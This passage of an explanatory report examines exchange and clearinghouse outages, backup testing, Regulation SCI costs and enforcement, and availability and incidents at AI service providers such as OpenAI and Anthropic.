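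The deadline also has to leave enough time for the switch. An operator with a two-hour recovery objective and a switch that takes 90 minutes has half an hour to decide. To gain more time, it has to make the switch faster or start preparing the backup at the first warning.

The comparison counts every hour of downtime equally, but an hour at night after Thanksgiving does less harm than an hour during a busy morning. This favors switching to the backup early when a fault starts in a quiet period and may last into a busy one. But downtime also doesn't measure the harm from lost or duplicated orders, which might justify waiting longer.

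### Weekend tests and live failover

US exchanges and their members rehearse these switches together, usually on a Saturday. CME Group's *2026 CME Globex Test Script* (2026) contains the instructions for CME's latest rehearsal, on 24 October 2026. The rehearsal was part of an annual industry-wide exercise run by the Futures Industry Association, a trade body. CME planned to move its markets to the New York-area site by 9 a.m. Eastern time and keep them open there for three hours, an hour less than in earlier exercises. Each firm would enter five to ten test trades, check that they reached its own records, and delete them.

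The test simulated the loss of the Aurora data centre, a scenario much like the outage eleven months earlier. CME made its high-speed link inside Aurora unavailable throughout, so firms with no other connection could not take part. This is more realistic than leaving the link on, and it lets firms discover that they lack an alternative before they need one. For most firms, finding out whether they can reach the backup is probably the main benefit of the test.

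A Saturday test leaves out much of what makes a real switch difficult. All live markets are closed, so no customer's order can go missing when CME changes sites. CME aims to finish the switch before firms start testing, so the firms do not experience the interruption. The load is also tiny. If 1,000 firms each entered ten trades, the backup would process 10,000 trades in three hours, whereas CME's customers traded more than 26 million contracts on an average day in October 2025. CME also chose the date months earlier, so nobody has to decide whether to switch.

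Even with a backup that worked perfectly in Saturday tests, CME could therefore have stayed closed for almost 11 hours that night in November, because the weak point was the decision to use the backup. Managers could practise that decision separately, without touching any systems, in an exercise where the estimated repair time keeps getting later.

An exchange would learn more by running a normal trading day from its backup. It could switch sites while the market was closed, to avoid putting orders at risk during the switch, and then test the backup with real loads and connections. But a fault in the backup during trading would hurt real investors, and operating the backup creates other risks. The New York failure began with routine maintenance that required staff to turn on the backup for only an evening. An exchange that seldom uses its backup avoids such mistakes in the short run but gets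 little practice at preventing them.

### Less time for maintenance

US share trading is moving to near-continuous hours from December 2026. Basar (2026), in *Nasdaq Advances Shift Towards More Connected Always-On Markets*, links this to growing demand for market data and technology. CME's futures already trade overnight on weekdays, and exchanges are now pushing towards trading every day of the week, according to WatersTechnology's *CME's Duffy addresses outages as exchanges push toward 24/7 trading* (2026). CME's chief executive had to discuss those plans alongside its recent failures, because further major outages on 27 January and 25 February 2026 had followed the one in November.

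Longer trading hours leave less time for work on the systems. In 2023 the New York exchange had a standard maintenance window of six and a half hours, from 5 p.m. to 11:30 p.m., followed by another ten hours before the opening auctions. A market that trades 23 hours a day, five days a week, would leave its staff one hour between sessions. Restarting the main system in New York took 32 minutes, so a single restart would take more than half of that hour, and a fault that staff noticed only after the hour ended would already be affecting trades. Long hardware jobs would have to move to the weekend, where they would compete for time with software releases and industry tests.

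If trading ran seven days a week, exchanges would lose even the weekend for maintenance and testing. An exchange would have to run the market from one site while its staff worked on the other, and then swap. Regular swaps would give staff and members live practice, which Saturday tests cannot. But the market would have no backup while one site was under maintenance, unless the exchange paid for a third, and each swap would add a risk that staff would leave the wrong system running.

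## How often the systems fail and what it costs

The SEC keeps the failure reports it receives under Regulation SCI confidential, so to work out how often the systems fail, outsiders have to use the SEC's own estimates, figures that clearinghouses publish about themselves, and payments to traders after individual outages.

### About five reported failures a year at each institution

US agencies have to estimate how much work their reporting rules create. For Regulation SCI, the SEC's *Reg. SCI and Form SCI Supporting Statement 2024* (2024) assumes five failures a year at each institution, not counting trivial ones, based on staff experience with past notices. The SEC expects the rule to cover an average of 50 institutions over the following three years, which makes about 250 reported failures a year, or about one per trading day.

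The SEC also estimates that each institution will tell its members about one intrusion and three disruptions or compliance issues a year. The fifth event is presumably one that members need not hear about, such as a fault in a surveillance system. Because the estimate combines disruptions with compliance issues, it doesn't show how often a system breaks the rules while running normally.

For trivial events, the SEC allows 40 hours of work on each quarterly summary, or 160 hours a year. If each event takes eight hours to write up, an institution would have 20 trivial events a year, or 80 percent of its total. At one hour each, it would have 160, or 97 percent. Most events are therefore probably trivial, but the exact share matters because each institution decides for itself which events are trivial.

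These estimates cannot show whether failures became more or less frequent. The SEC updated the number of institutions in both its *Reg. SCI and Form SCI Supporting Statement 2021* (2021) and the 2024 successor, but kept the hours and costs for each institution unchanged.

Even the real number of reports would be easy to misread. Companies often own several exchanges that share technology, so one fault can produce several reports. The network fault at Nasdaq in October 2026, for example, affected three share markets. A single institution's count can also vary widely by chance. If failures occur independently at an average of five a year, the yearly count will be between one and nine about 96 percent of the time. An exchange that reports eight failures one year and three the next may not have improved. Across the whole industry, chance would usually move a total of 250 up or down by no more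 than about 30, so a fall to 180 would be hard to attribute to chance.

### Availability depends on the hours chosen

Every quarter, large clearinghouses publish the number and total length of their system failures in a format set by the two international bodies behind Principle 17. Each disclosure covers the previous 12 months, so a reader who added up four consecutive disclosures could count the same outage four times.

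CME Clearing, CME Group's clearinghouse, reported seven outages totalling 16 hours 50 minutes in 2025. Its availability depends on how many hours the system should have been working, and the table shows four possibilities. The second schedule is close to that of CME's futures markets. The last row is calculated as if 11 hours of the outages fell overnight, as CME's trading halt that November did.

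| Scheduled operation | Hours a year | Outage time counted | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every hour of the year | 8,760 | 16 h 50 min | 99.81% |
| 23 hours a day, five days a week | 5,980 | 16 h 50 min | 99.72% |
| Eight hours a day, 250 days a year, if every outage fell within those hours | 2,000 | 16 h 50 min | 99.16% |
| The same eight hours, if 11 hours of outages fell overnight | 2,000 | 5 h 50 min | 99.71% |

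The same outages make the system unavailable for between 0.19 and 0.84 percent of its scheduled time. Availability is therefore below 99.9 percent in every case, a level that would allow less than nine hours of downtime a year even in a system that runs around the clock. But a clearinghouse whose outages all happened at night could truthfully report 100 percent availability for the business day, so a regulator that sets an availability target also has to specify which hours count.

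The average length of an outage can also mislead. CME Clearing's seven outages lasted 2 hours 24 minutes on average, longer than the two-hour recovery objective for important clearinghouses. But if one of them lasted 11 hours, the other six averaged only 58 minutes. Counting how many missed the objective would require the length of each outage, not just the total.

Operators also have to decide what counts as being down. In August 2013, Nasdaq's data feed was working again within 30 minutes, but investors could not trade for about three hours. When the New York Stock Exchange's opening auctions failed in 2023, its trading system was up the whole time, so a measure of uptime alone would have recorded no failure.

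### What outages do to prices and trading

In its proposal to extend Regulation SCI (Federal Register, 2023), the SEC described how an outage can harm people who do not use the failed system. When trading halts, prices take longer to reflect news. If index options stop trading, investors also find it harder to price and hedge related securities. A delay at a clearinghouse can make trading firms post more collateral and discourage them from taking new positions. The SEC considered most of these effects impractical to quantify.

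The Australian closure of November 2020 gives some idea of what an outage costs. Trading on ASX that day was about A$9.4 billion below the previous week's daily average, and trades elsewhere after the closure made up at most 0.15 percent of the shortfall. Some investors presumably waited until the next day, so the shortfall overstates the harm. Those who could not wait paid much more to trade, because the gap between buying and selling prices on the rival exchange had widened sharply.

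That comparison has no control group. If alarming news had arrived the same morning, the gap would have widened even without the outage. Researchers can separate the two effects by comparing the affected shares with similar ones that kept trading normally. Suppose the gap widens from 4 cents to 7 in the affected shares and from 4 cents to 5 in the others. The outage then accounts for about 2 of the 3 extra cents. An investor usually pays half the gap on each trade, so the outage costs 1 cent a share, or $10,000 on a million shares.

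The failed auctions of 2023 provide an unusually good control group. For most of the New York exchange's listed securities, the backup system connected to the data feed first, but for the other 597 the main system connected first. The order probably had little to do with the companies concerned, so comparing the two groups' prices that morning would be close to an experiment. It would measure the effect of losing an auction rather than a whole exchange. The partial halt at NYSE Arca in March 2015 offers another test, because for about two hours the affected securities could trade everywhere except on Arca.

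Standard estimates of downtime costs are a poor guide to these losses. The SEC cited a 2016 survey by the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, in which an unplanned data centre outage cost an average of $8,851 a minute. At that rate, the New York exchange's three-and-a-half-hour halt in July 2015 would have cost about $1.9 million. The failed auctions of 2023 would have cost nothing because the system never went down, yet the exchange paid its members over $5.77 million. Surveys of operators also mostly miss other people's losses.

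### What compliance costs

The SEC estimates the cost of Regulation SCI's paperwork by multiplying staff hours by hourly rates, such as $316 for a senior systems analyst and $589 for a chief compliance officer. The table adds up the SEC's 2024 estimates for one exchange's main recurring duties.

| Duty | Staff hours a year | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing and updating policies | 446 | $166,000 |
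| Reporting five non-trivial failures to the SEC | 314 | $119,000 |
| Summarising trivial failures every quarter | 160 | $61,000 |
| Informing members about failures | 148 | $65,000 |
| Reporting system changes | 515 | $173,000 |
| Conducting and submitting the yearly review | 691 | $248,000 |
| Arranging backup tests with members | 135 | $40,000 |
| Total | 2,409 | $872,000 |

The hours amount to little more than one full-time job, though they are spread over many people. The yearly review costs the most, and systems analysts account for more than half of its hours. Reporting each non-trivial failure to the SEC costs about $24,000. A newly covered institution would also spend about $526,000 to write its first policies and set up its backup tests.

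These numbers are informed guesses, and the SEC has reused them for years. It asked for comments on the 2024 estimates and received none. The industry may have found them reasonable, or perhaps nobody thought objecting was worth the effort.

The table leaves out most engineering costs. In 2023 the SEC estimated that its proposed changes to the policy requirements would cost the 47 existing institutions between $2.6 million and $19.1 million a year, not counting paperwork. It calculated this as 20 percent of its estimate for the requirements already in force, so that estimate must be roughly $13 million to $96 million a year, or about $280,000 to $2 million per institution. The SEC counts only what the rule adds to an institution's spending, so its estimates exclude, for example, a second data centre that an exchange would have built anyway.

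In *US Securities and Exchange Commission Proposes Three Rules Related to Cybersecurity* (2023), the law firm Sidley called Regulation SCI "highly prescriptive and burdensome" and cited SEC estimates of nearly $2 million in initial costs and $1.2 million a year. These figures must be for one institution, because 50 yearly reviews alone would cost about $12 million.

By these estimates, paperwork and engineering together cost the industry between $56 million and $139 million a year. Nasdaq proposed to pay its members up to $62 million after the Facebook launch, so the rule would cover its costs if it prevented one or two failures of that size every year, or a larger number of small ones. This calculation leaves out what brokers spend on joining backup tests and the effects of delay. The SEC acknowledged in the Federal Register that complying with the rule can make system changes slower and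 more expensive, and some of the delayed changes may be fixes for faults.

### Did the rule keep exchanges running in March 2020?

When the pandemic reached the United States in March 2020, share prices fell sharply, trading volumes soared and many traders had to work from home. US exchanges kept running. Trading in all shares paused four times that month, but only because prices had fallen far enough to trigger automatic halts, which worked as designed.

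Tom Gira, the FINRA executive then responsible for market regulation, called this resilience surprising in a podcast that April and said "a lot of credit goes to the SEC" for adopting Regulation SCI. An article in a trade publication argued that the September 2001 attacks and Hurricane Sandy in 2012 had exposed weaknesses in financial firms' contingency plans, and that the rule had left firms better prepared for the pandemic. The SEC quoted both in the Federal Register when it proposed extending the rule to more firms.

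Gira knew the industry well but was not a neutral observer, since FINRA is both supervised by the SEC and subject to the rule. The claim is still plausible, because exchanges had been estimating their future loads and running stress tests under the rule for more than four years, and March 2020 brought the kind of load those duties are meant to prepare them for. Robinhood, a retail broker outside the rule, did much worse and was down for almost the whole trading day on 2 March.

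But Robinhood is a weak comparison, because it was a young company with a fast-growing customer base, while the exchanges had decades of experience and had followed the SEC's voluntary policy on capacity since 1989. A better comparison would be with similar American exchanges that did not have to comply with the rule, but there are none.

The exchanges also had commercial reasons to build spare capacity. Trading had grown for years, and an exchange that cannot handle more orders loses business to its rivals. Processors and networks had become faster and cheaper since 2015, so exchanges would have gained capacity without any rule, just by replacing old equipment on their normal schedule. The failures of 2012 to 2015 had embarrassed several exchanges and might have persuaded them to invest more even if the SEC had done nothing.

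One successful month is also limited evidence that the rule works, because exchanges usually get through a busy month. Suppose their chance of doing so is 70 percent without the rule, and the rule either raises it to 95 percent or has no effect. Someone who thought these two possibilities equally likely should, after one successful month, raise the probability that the rule works from 50 percent to only about 58 percent, or 95 / (95 + 70).

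The surge in trading in March 2020 also tested capacity much more than it tested controls on software changes. Exchanges may have postponed upgrades that month to avoid risk, which would have removed a common cause of failure. Heavy trading did not cause the closures in Tokyo and Australia later that year. The exchanges' success in March is therefore weak evidence that Regulation SCI prevents failures like those.

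After more than seven years of collecting reports, the SEC wrote in the same 2023 proposal that it lacked the information to predict how much the rule would reduce the frequency and severity of failures.

### Data for a fair test

A before-and-after test needs a measure of failure that did not change when the rule took effect. Reports to the SEC don't qualify, because the rule changed what institutions had to report. Archives of the shared data feeds are more promising, because they show a gap when one exchange stops publishing quotes while its rivals continue, whatever the reporting rules were at the time. Researchers could count such gaps for ten years on either side of 2015 and adjust for the number of messages and software releases. The count would leave out failures in which quotes keep flowing, such as the one in New York in July 2015.

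Serious outages are rare enough to make even this test difficult. The United States had 24 registered exchanges in 2023. Suppose each averaged one major outage every ten years before the rule and one every 20 years after it. Researchers would expect 24 outages in the decade before the rule and 12 in the decade after. A difference that large would arise by chance about one time in 20, so two decades of data would barely be enough to detect a halving. Many exchanges share owners and software, so their failures are not independent and the evidence would be weaker still. Shorter outages are more common and would give a clearer result, provided they have the same causes as the long ones.

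Within the United States, researchers could compare alternative trading systems just above the rule's volume threshold with those just below it. But the rule covered only seven of these systems in 2023, and a system that deliberately stays below the threshold may differ from the others in more than size. The SEC's 2023 proposal would have extended the rule to 17 large brokers. Researchers could then have compared those brokers with slightly smaller ones before and after the change, but the SEC withdrew the proposal.

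Comparing countries would provide more exchanges and dates to study. The EU's capacity standard took effect in January 2018 and DORA in January 2025, so researchers could check whether outages in Europe fell after each date relative to outages at exchanges elsewhere. They would need to define outages the same way everywhere and know the cause of each one. A capacity rule should reduce failures from heavy load but not failures from bad upgrades. If both fell equally, something other than the rule would probably be responsible.

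## What enforcement and inspections reveal

Outsiders learn how an institution complied with Regulation SCI mainly when the SEC issues an enforcement order against it. Between 2018 and 2026 the SEC charged violations of the rule in at least six orders, all of them settlements.

### A backup plan that relied on a sister exchange

The first charge under the rule concerned disaster planning rather than an outage. From November 2015, when they first had to comply, until November 2016, the New York Stock Exchange and NYSE American planned to stay closed if a disaster disabled their data centre in New Jersey. According to the SEC's order of March 2018, their sister exchange Arca would have taken over, operating from its backup site in Chicago. It would have run the two exchanges' opening and closing auctions and labelled those trades as theirs, but all other trading would have followed Arca's rules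 and counted as Arca's.

Investors could still have traded the shares under this plan. But Regulation SCI applies to each exchange separately, and the two exchanges had no adequate plan for resuming their own trading. An inspector could find this kind of violation by reading the plan, without waiting for a disaster.

The three exchanges paid $14 million, which also settled four other matters, so outsiders cannot tell how much was for the backup plan. For three years, each exchange's chief executive had to certify that the exchange had taken reasonable steps to file its trading rules with the SEC and follow them. Senior managers also had to meet SEC staff every year to discuss the same duties, but neither requirement covered backups.

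In two of the other matters, the software worked as its designers intended, but using it still broke the law. On 24 August 2015, sharp price swings triggered automatic trading pauses in hundreds of securities. Arca limited how far prices could move in the auctions that ended these pauses, although its published rules provided for such limits only at the open and close. The limits slowed the return to a stable price and contributed to further pauses. Of Arca's 999 pauses that day, 697 were repeats.

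The other matter began in 2013, when a trader complained that someone's visible order kept appearing at the same price as the trader's hidden ones. Exchange staff looked for a defect, found that the system matched its specification, and closed the case. But the exchange's rules did not make clear that one type of order could reveal another. To catch this omission, testers needed to compare the specification with the rules as well as the software with the specification.

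### A clearinghouse that inspectors had warned

The Options Clearing Corporation (OCC) is the only clearinghouse for options listed on US exchanges, and the SEC must inspect it at least once a year. Inspectors warned OCC about weaknesses before its November 2015 deadline for complying with Regulation SCI. OCC missed the deadline, and some of its policies were still deficient almost four years later, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of The Options Clearing Corporation* (2019). It lacked adequate policies for installing suppliers' security patches, protecting certain data in the cloud, keeping a complete list of network devices and detecting threats promptly.

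The order does not mention any resulting outage or intrusion. Most of it concerns financial risk, such as OCC's failure to conduct monthly reviews of the models that determine how much collateral its members must post. OCC agreed to pay $15 million to the SEC and $5 million to the CFTC, and had to hire an independent auditor to check its repairs. The SEC (2019) said its inspections had led to the investigation.

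OCC then made an error in carrying out one of the repairs for which the SEC had given it credit in that settlement. In June 2019 the SEC had approved adding the cost of selling off a failed member's positions to two of OCC's calculations, the collateral each member posts and the size of the clearing fund. The fund is a pool of members' money that covers losses if a member fails. In October 2019, a month after the settlement, OCC changed the software for collateral but not for the fund. The SEC's *In the Matter of The Options Clearing Corporation* (2023) found that the fund was too small at times over the next 18 months, by as much as $588 million.

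OCC had several chances to catch the omission. Separate teams worked on the two systems, and neither took on the job of connecting them. Early project documents called for testers to verify that the fund calculation left the new cost out. Staff later recorded the missing work in a new tracking system, but managers gave it a low priority, and the project-closing checklist did not require anyone to look at unfinished tasks. The specialists who validated OCC's models examined each one separately, and the internal auditors relied on the specialists. SEC staff asked in November 2018 how the fund calculation would treat the cost, but they could not learn what the software would do from an answer about the intended rule.

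An employee noticed the problem on 21 April 2021 while reviewing OCC's answers to unrelated SEC questions. OCC told SEC staff two weeks later. It did not file a notice under Regulation SCI until 30 July, when it included the fault in its quarterly list of trivial events. The SEC decided the fault was not trivial, although the fund could still have covered the failure of its largest member under extreme conditions. OCC paid the SEC $17 million, and the CFTC (2023) imposed another $5 million.

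OCC's fault was a systems compliance issue because the software kept running but produced numbers that broke OCC's own rules. More layers of review might not have helped, since each reviewer checked one part or trusted an earlier check. A single test that followed the new cost from the approved rule to the final size of the fund would have exposed the error.

### Four days before the regulator knew

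On Thursday 15 April 2021, an outside company warned Intercontinental Exchange (ICE), the owner of the New York Stock Exchange, about a previously unknown flaw in equipment its employees used to connect remotely to its network. By Friday afternoon ICE had found malicious code on one device, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Intercontinental Exchange Inc* (2024). Its security team took the device offline and hired outside investigators. The following Tuesday, the team concluded that the attackers had got no further than the device. That day, nine ICE subsidiaries covered by Regulation SCI classified the intrusion as trivial and planned to include it in their next quarterly reports. Two days later, SEC staff contacted ICE on their own initiative while assessing reports of similar vulnerabilities.

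ICE's response plan was partly to blame. Under the plan, the subsidiaries' compliance staff were supposed to learn of any intrusion as quickly as possible, but they received email alerts only if the security team rated an incident "high" or "critical". The team rated this one "medium" on Friday, so the people responsible for notifying the SEC did not hear about it until Tuesday. By then the team had raised the rating to "high" because the attackers had taken configuration data and some user information. Also on Tuesday, the subsidiaries called the intrusion trivial under the SEC's rule, so ICE's ratings and the SEC's rule evidently used different criteria.

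Regulation SCI requires an institution to give immediate notice of an event unless it reasonably estimates straight away that the event is trivial. In May 2024 ICE agreed to pay $10 million for causing its subsidiaries to violate this duty. The order did not require an auditor or any particular repairs.

The SEC argues for early notice because an institution often cannot tell at first how serious an event is or whether the same thing is happening elsewhere, so it should not be the only one to decide whether the regulator needs to know. The agency's enforcement director added when announcing the settlement (SEC (2024)) that reports from several institutions would let the agency act quickly to protect markets. This case supports the argument, because the flaw affected several organisations. The first notice can be a phone call, and the institution can later downgrade the event.

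Two of the SEC's five commissioners, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, objected to the penalty. In a joint statement quoted in InvestmentNews' *$10M penalty vs. NYSE parent goes too far, say SEC commissioners*, they called it "disproportionately large" for late notice of an event that turned out to be trivial. They thought the penalty suggested the SEC cared more about large penalties than about getting important institutions to fix their vulnerabilities. An ICE spokesperson said the failed attack had no impact on market operations. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *A $10 Million Civil Penalty for Delayed Reporting* noted that the penalty appeared to be the SEC's second largest over a cyber incident at the time.

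The two sides were mostly answering different questions. The intrusion was found to be trivial on Tuesday, but ICE did not know that on Friday, so the finding does not show that it was allowed to keep quiet then. The finding is a good reason for a smaller penalty, though, and the commissioners' quoted objection is to the amount.

The penalty may also encourage firms to label events trivial before investigating them. If ICE had reasonably estimated on Friday that the intrusion was trivial, it could have waited for the quarterly report. Fear of a large penalty could instead lead firms to call the SEC whenever they are unsure, as the agency wants. To discourage premature labels, the SEC has to check them, as it did at OCC.

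### Penalties that do not match the harm

The latest Regulation SCI order was against OTC Link, a broker that runs trading systems for shares not listed on exchanges. In September 2026 the SEC censured it and fined it $575,000 for longstanding violations, according to Newsroom America's *SEC Censures OTC Link LLC Over Repeated Regulation SCI Failures* (2026). The table compares the six orders.

| Order | Violation of Regulation SCI | Known effect | Penalty to the SEC |
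|---|---|---|---|
| New York exchanges, 2018 | Inadequate backup plans | None | $14 million, including four other matters |
| OCC, 2019 | Weak security policies | None | $15 million, mostly about financial risk |
| OCC, 2023 | Late notice of a systems compliance issue | Clearing fund up to $588 million too small | $17 million, including breaches of clearing rules |
| ICE, 2024 | Late notice of an intrusion | None on market operations, according to ICE | $10 million |
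| New York Stock Exchange, March 2026 | No procedure for checking that auctions had run | Thousands of cancelled trades | $9 million, including a breach of its own rules |
| OTC Link, September 2026 | Longstanding violations | Not announced | $575,000 |

The New York Stock Exchange paid less for failing to run 2,824 auctions than its parent, ICE, had paid for late notice of an intrusion that had little effect. The exchange had compensated its members, which may explain part of the difference. The SEC also cited earlier violations by several ICE subsidiaries as a reason for the size of ICE's penalty, and the SEC's leadership changed between the two orders. The penalties are a poor measure of how dangerous each failure was.

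### Australia's inquiry into a whole company

Australia's regulators had dealt with ASX's failures one at a time, adding licence conditions after the 2020 closure and lowering a rating after the 2024 settlement failure. In June 2025 ASIC opened a broader inquiry into the ASX group's governance, capability and risk management, and appointed outside experts to conduct it. After the experts' interim report that December, ASX agreed to hold an extra A$150 million of capital and to rework its improvement programme.

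An inquiry like this can look for causes shared by several failures, such as underinvestment or weak board oversight, even if no single failure broke a specific rule. The SEC's orders rarely go that far because they have to link facts to violations. The capital requirement also differs from a fine because ASX keeps the money but cannot use it freely. If ASX could otherwise earn 8 percent a year and earns 4 percent on safe assets instead, the requirement costs it A$6 million for each year it lasts. Japan ordered specific repairs after the Tokyo outage and imposed no fine.

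### The expansion that the SEC abandoned

In 2023 the SEC proposed to strengthen Regulation SCI in three areas, the first of which was suppliers. Institutions would have had to review their contracts with cloud companies and other outside providers, assess the risks, and plan for losing any provider on which a critical system depended. This would have brought US rules closer to the EU's rules for financial firms, though the SEC would not have supervised the suppliers directly.

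On cybersecurity, the proposal would have required penetration tests every year instead of every three. It would also have covered attacks that disrupt a system without breaking into it, such as floods of meaningless traffic. Institutions would have had to report every intrusion immediately, even a trivial one. ICE could not then have argued about how serious its intrusion was, but SEC staff would have received many more unimportant reports.

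The third change would have extended the rule to 17 of the largest brokers and some other firms, addressing the gap that Knight Capital's failure exposed in 2012. The trade association SIFMA opposed including brokers, arguing that other rules already governed their technology and that customers could switch brokers more easily than clearinghouses. An investor placing an order can switch more easily, but that does not address failures like Knight's, in which the broker's own orders did the damage.

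The SEC withdrew the proposal on 12 June 2025, along with 13 others on subjects ranging from shareholder votes to investment advisers. *Withdrawal of Proposed Regulatory Actions* (2025) states that the agency does not intend to adopt them and would have to issue a new proposal to return to any of these subjects. Withdrawing so many proposals at once looks more like a change of policy under new leadership than a judgment on Regulation SCI, and the 2014 rule remains in force.

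### Fewer technical cases, but not for exchanges so far

The SEC's enforcement priorities changed as well. In *SEC's History Undercuts Its 'Back To Basics' Rationale*, Gerald Hodgkins, a lawyer at Covington, writes that the agency now puts fraud ahead of technical violations and that its enforcement activity has fallen drastically. He argues that this departs from decades of practice, in which the SEC also enforced rules meant to prevent harm. Regulation SCI is such a rule, and an exchange with a poor backup plan can violate it without defrauding or harming anyone.

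Exchanges still face enforcement, however. Two of the six Regulation SCI orders date from 2026. On 4 December 2026, Nasdaq also agreed to pay $8 million over its review of more than 50 small companies' listing applications (Prentice, Heavey and Jackson, 2026, *Nasdaq to pay $8 mln to settle US SEC charges*). That case did not involve computer systems, but the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, said it was fundamental that exchanges follow their own rules. Nasdaq did not admit wrongdoing and said the dispute was over how much discretion its rule allowed.

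It is too early to conclude that the SEC will keep enforcing its rules on market systems under its new priorities. The ICE order and the New York exchange's 2026 order each came about three years after the events, so the cases the SEC settles now partly reflect investigations that began under earlier leaders. If the SEC has stopped opening such investigations, the effect may not be visible until 2028.

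### From inspections to conclusions about compliance

SEC staff helped uncover several of these violations. Inspectors found OCC's security weaknesses, an SEC request led an OCC employee to find the error in the clearing fund, and SEC staff contacted ICE before hearing from the company. These cases suggest that rules based on self-reporting still need a regulator that makes its own inquiries.

Bringing charges based on inspections is controversial. In 2024 the CFTC brought its first cases under a broad principle that requires swap trading venues to safeguard their systems. Pham (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Caroline D. Pham on SEF Enforcement Actions*, objected that the cases grew out of inspections and that the agency had given no fair notice of its stricter reading. In Pham's view, a venue with deficient systems has not necessarily failed to implement a safeguards programme.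 The objection has some force when a rule is vague and the inspection is the first warning, but much less in a case like OCC's in 2019, where inspectors had identified the weaknesses before the compliance deadline. Firms may also become less open with inspectors if they expect every weakness to lead to a penalty.

The number of enforcement orders is a poor guide to how common violations are. The SEC's estimate of about 250 non-trivial failures a year implies roughly 2,700 since institutions first had to comply, yet only three of the six orders clearly concern a particular failure. The small number of orders could mean that most institutions comply well, that inspectors settle most problems privately, or that the SEC misses them.

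Outsiders could estimate ordinary compliance if the SEC published, without naming institutions, how many of those it inspected each year had tested their backups, kept complete lists of their devices or misclassified failures as trivial. The figures would be most useful if inspectors chose some institutions at random, because inspections prompted by suspicion will find more problems than a typical institution has.

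## How deployed AI systems have failed

Outsiders know about AI failures mostly from what developers choose to publish, though some laws now require reports of serious events. Most of the record comes from three companies: OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and xAI, now part of SpaceX, which makes Grok. Each also sells access through an API, which lets other companies' software send requests to its models. Each company lists current faults on a status page and sometimes publishes an explanation afterwards.

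### Outages after changes

The table lists five outages that OpenAI (2026) explained on its status page. Each began with a change to software, configuration or network equipment.

| Date in 2026 | What changed | Duration | How service returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 February | A routine release deleted a setting needed to route requests | 20 minutes | The release finished and installed correct copies |
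| 2 June | A new configuration made one internal service open connections over and over | 2 h 15 min | Engineers disabled the configuration and redirected traffic |
| 14 July | A routing change sent too much traffic to a small part of the system | 40 minutes | Engineers reversed the change |
| 23 July | A supplier's maintenance system removed network routes | 6 h 42 min, in two waves | The supplier reversed the change and later lifted its traffic blocks |
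| 25 July | A configuration update did not suit the version of a service already running | 51 minutes, then 34 | Engineers rolled the update back twice |

According to OpenAI, requests failed on 14 July because a routing change had concentrated them on too few machines. A stress test of the whole service might not have revealed this problem, because total capacity was sufficient.

On 25 July, engineers removed the faulty configuration and tried to block it, but the rollback lasted only an hour and a half. OpenAI explained that a bug in the deployment system kept the block from working, so an automated release installed the configuration again. Something similar happened at the New York Stock Exchange in 2023, when a restart cleared false data from the main system and another system then supplied it again.

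Suppliers caused some of the longer outages. On 23 July 2026, routine maintenance by one of OpenAI's suppliers spread to equipment it was not meant to touch. Once the network had recovered, the supplier's automatic defences against floods of malicious traffic began dropping OpenAI's legitimate traffic, according to OpenAI. OpenAI did not name the supplier, but Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* reports that Microsoft's list of Azure cloud failures includes one in the western United States that day, so the supplier was probably Microsoft.

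In November 2025 a networking supplier's faulty configuration blocked OpenAI's websites for about three hours, but not its mobile apps or API (OpenAI, 2025). The supplier was almost certainly Cloudflare, which had a worldwide failure that month. Cloudflare's many locations gave little protection because the company had sent the same bad file to all of them, according to Info-Tech Research Group, a consultancy.

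Some changes are slow to undo. In June 2025 an operating system update disconnected many of the servers that run OpenAI's models. About 35 percent of ChatGPT requests and 25 percent of API requests failed at the peak, and the worst period lasted six hours. According to OpenAI, engineers had to reinstall software on the affected servers.

Several outages stopped people from signing in, which shows that an AI service can have a single point of failure outside its models. The faults of 2 June and 25 July disrupted the services that check users' identities. Another OpenAI outage in July 2026 followed the loss of one regional copy of an identity database, according to ilert's *OpenAI*. On 28 April, users could not reach the claude.ai website for 78 minutes, and login errors also affected the API and Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Claude.ai unavailable and elevated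 errors on the API* (2026).

Anthropic explains its outages less often. On 13 November 2026, users had trouble logging in for about two hours. An hour later, a wider fault affected the website, the API and Claude Code for two and a half hours. Some scheduled tasks ran more than two hours late and others never ran. Anthropic (2026) gave no cause for either fault in its log.

### Availability figures and what they omit

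Developers publish availability over a rolling 90 days, which is 2,160 hours. The table converts the percentages into lost time.

| 90 days to | Service | Availability | Time lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late April 2026 | Claude API | 99.05% | 20.5 hours |
| 10 June 2026 | claude.ai | 98.82% | 25.5 hours |
| 10 June 2026 | Claude API | 99.17% | 17.9 hours |
| 26 August 2026 | claude.ai | 99.36% | 13.8 hours |
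| 26 August 2026 | Claude API | 99.46% | 11.7 hours |
| 4 September 2026 | ChatGPT | 99.64% | 7.8 hours |
| 4 September 2026 | OpenAI's APIs | 99.94% | 1.3 hours |

The April figure comes from Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026), which called it substandard for business software. The June and August figures come from Anthropic's status pages (Anthropic 2026; Anthropic), and Notebookcheck collected the September figures. By comparison, CME's clearinghouse lost less than 17 hours in all of 2025, a bad year for the company.

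ChatGPT's availability fell during 2026. From December 2025 to March 2026, OpenAI reported 99.91 percent, equivalent to about two hours of downtime in 90 days. Claude's availability improved over the summer. Anthropic's separate service for government customers had higher availability than its main products, at 99.92 percent in June and 100 percent in August. The figures don't show whether that service is better engineered, changes less often or has fewer users.

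Published availability figures can miss failures that affect users. In early September, OpenAI's status page showed 100 percent availability for Codex over the previous 90 days, although OpenAI's own write-ups reported errors for some Codex users on 23 and 25 July. OpenAI averages its figures across models, customer tiers and types of error, so a fault that seriously affects some customers may barely change the published figure.

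OpenAI had at least one incident open for 58 percent of the hours in July 2026 but only 9 percent in August, according to *OpenAI Outage History* (2026) by Pingoru, a company that tracks status pages. Many of the incidents affected minor features or few people, so the July figure overstates the disruption about as much as a nearly perfect uptime percentage understates it. Pingoru counted 35 incidents in July and 22 in August, while Notebookcheck counted 36 and 19 on OpenAI's own list.

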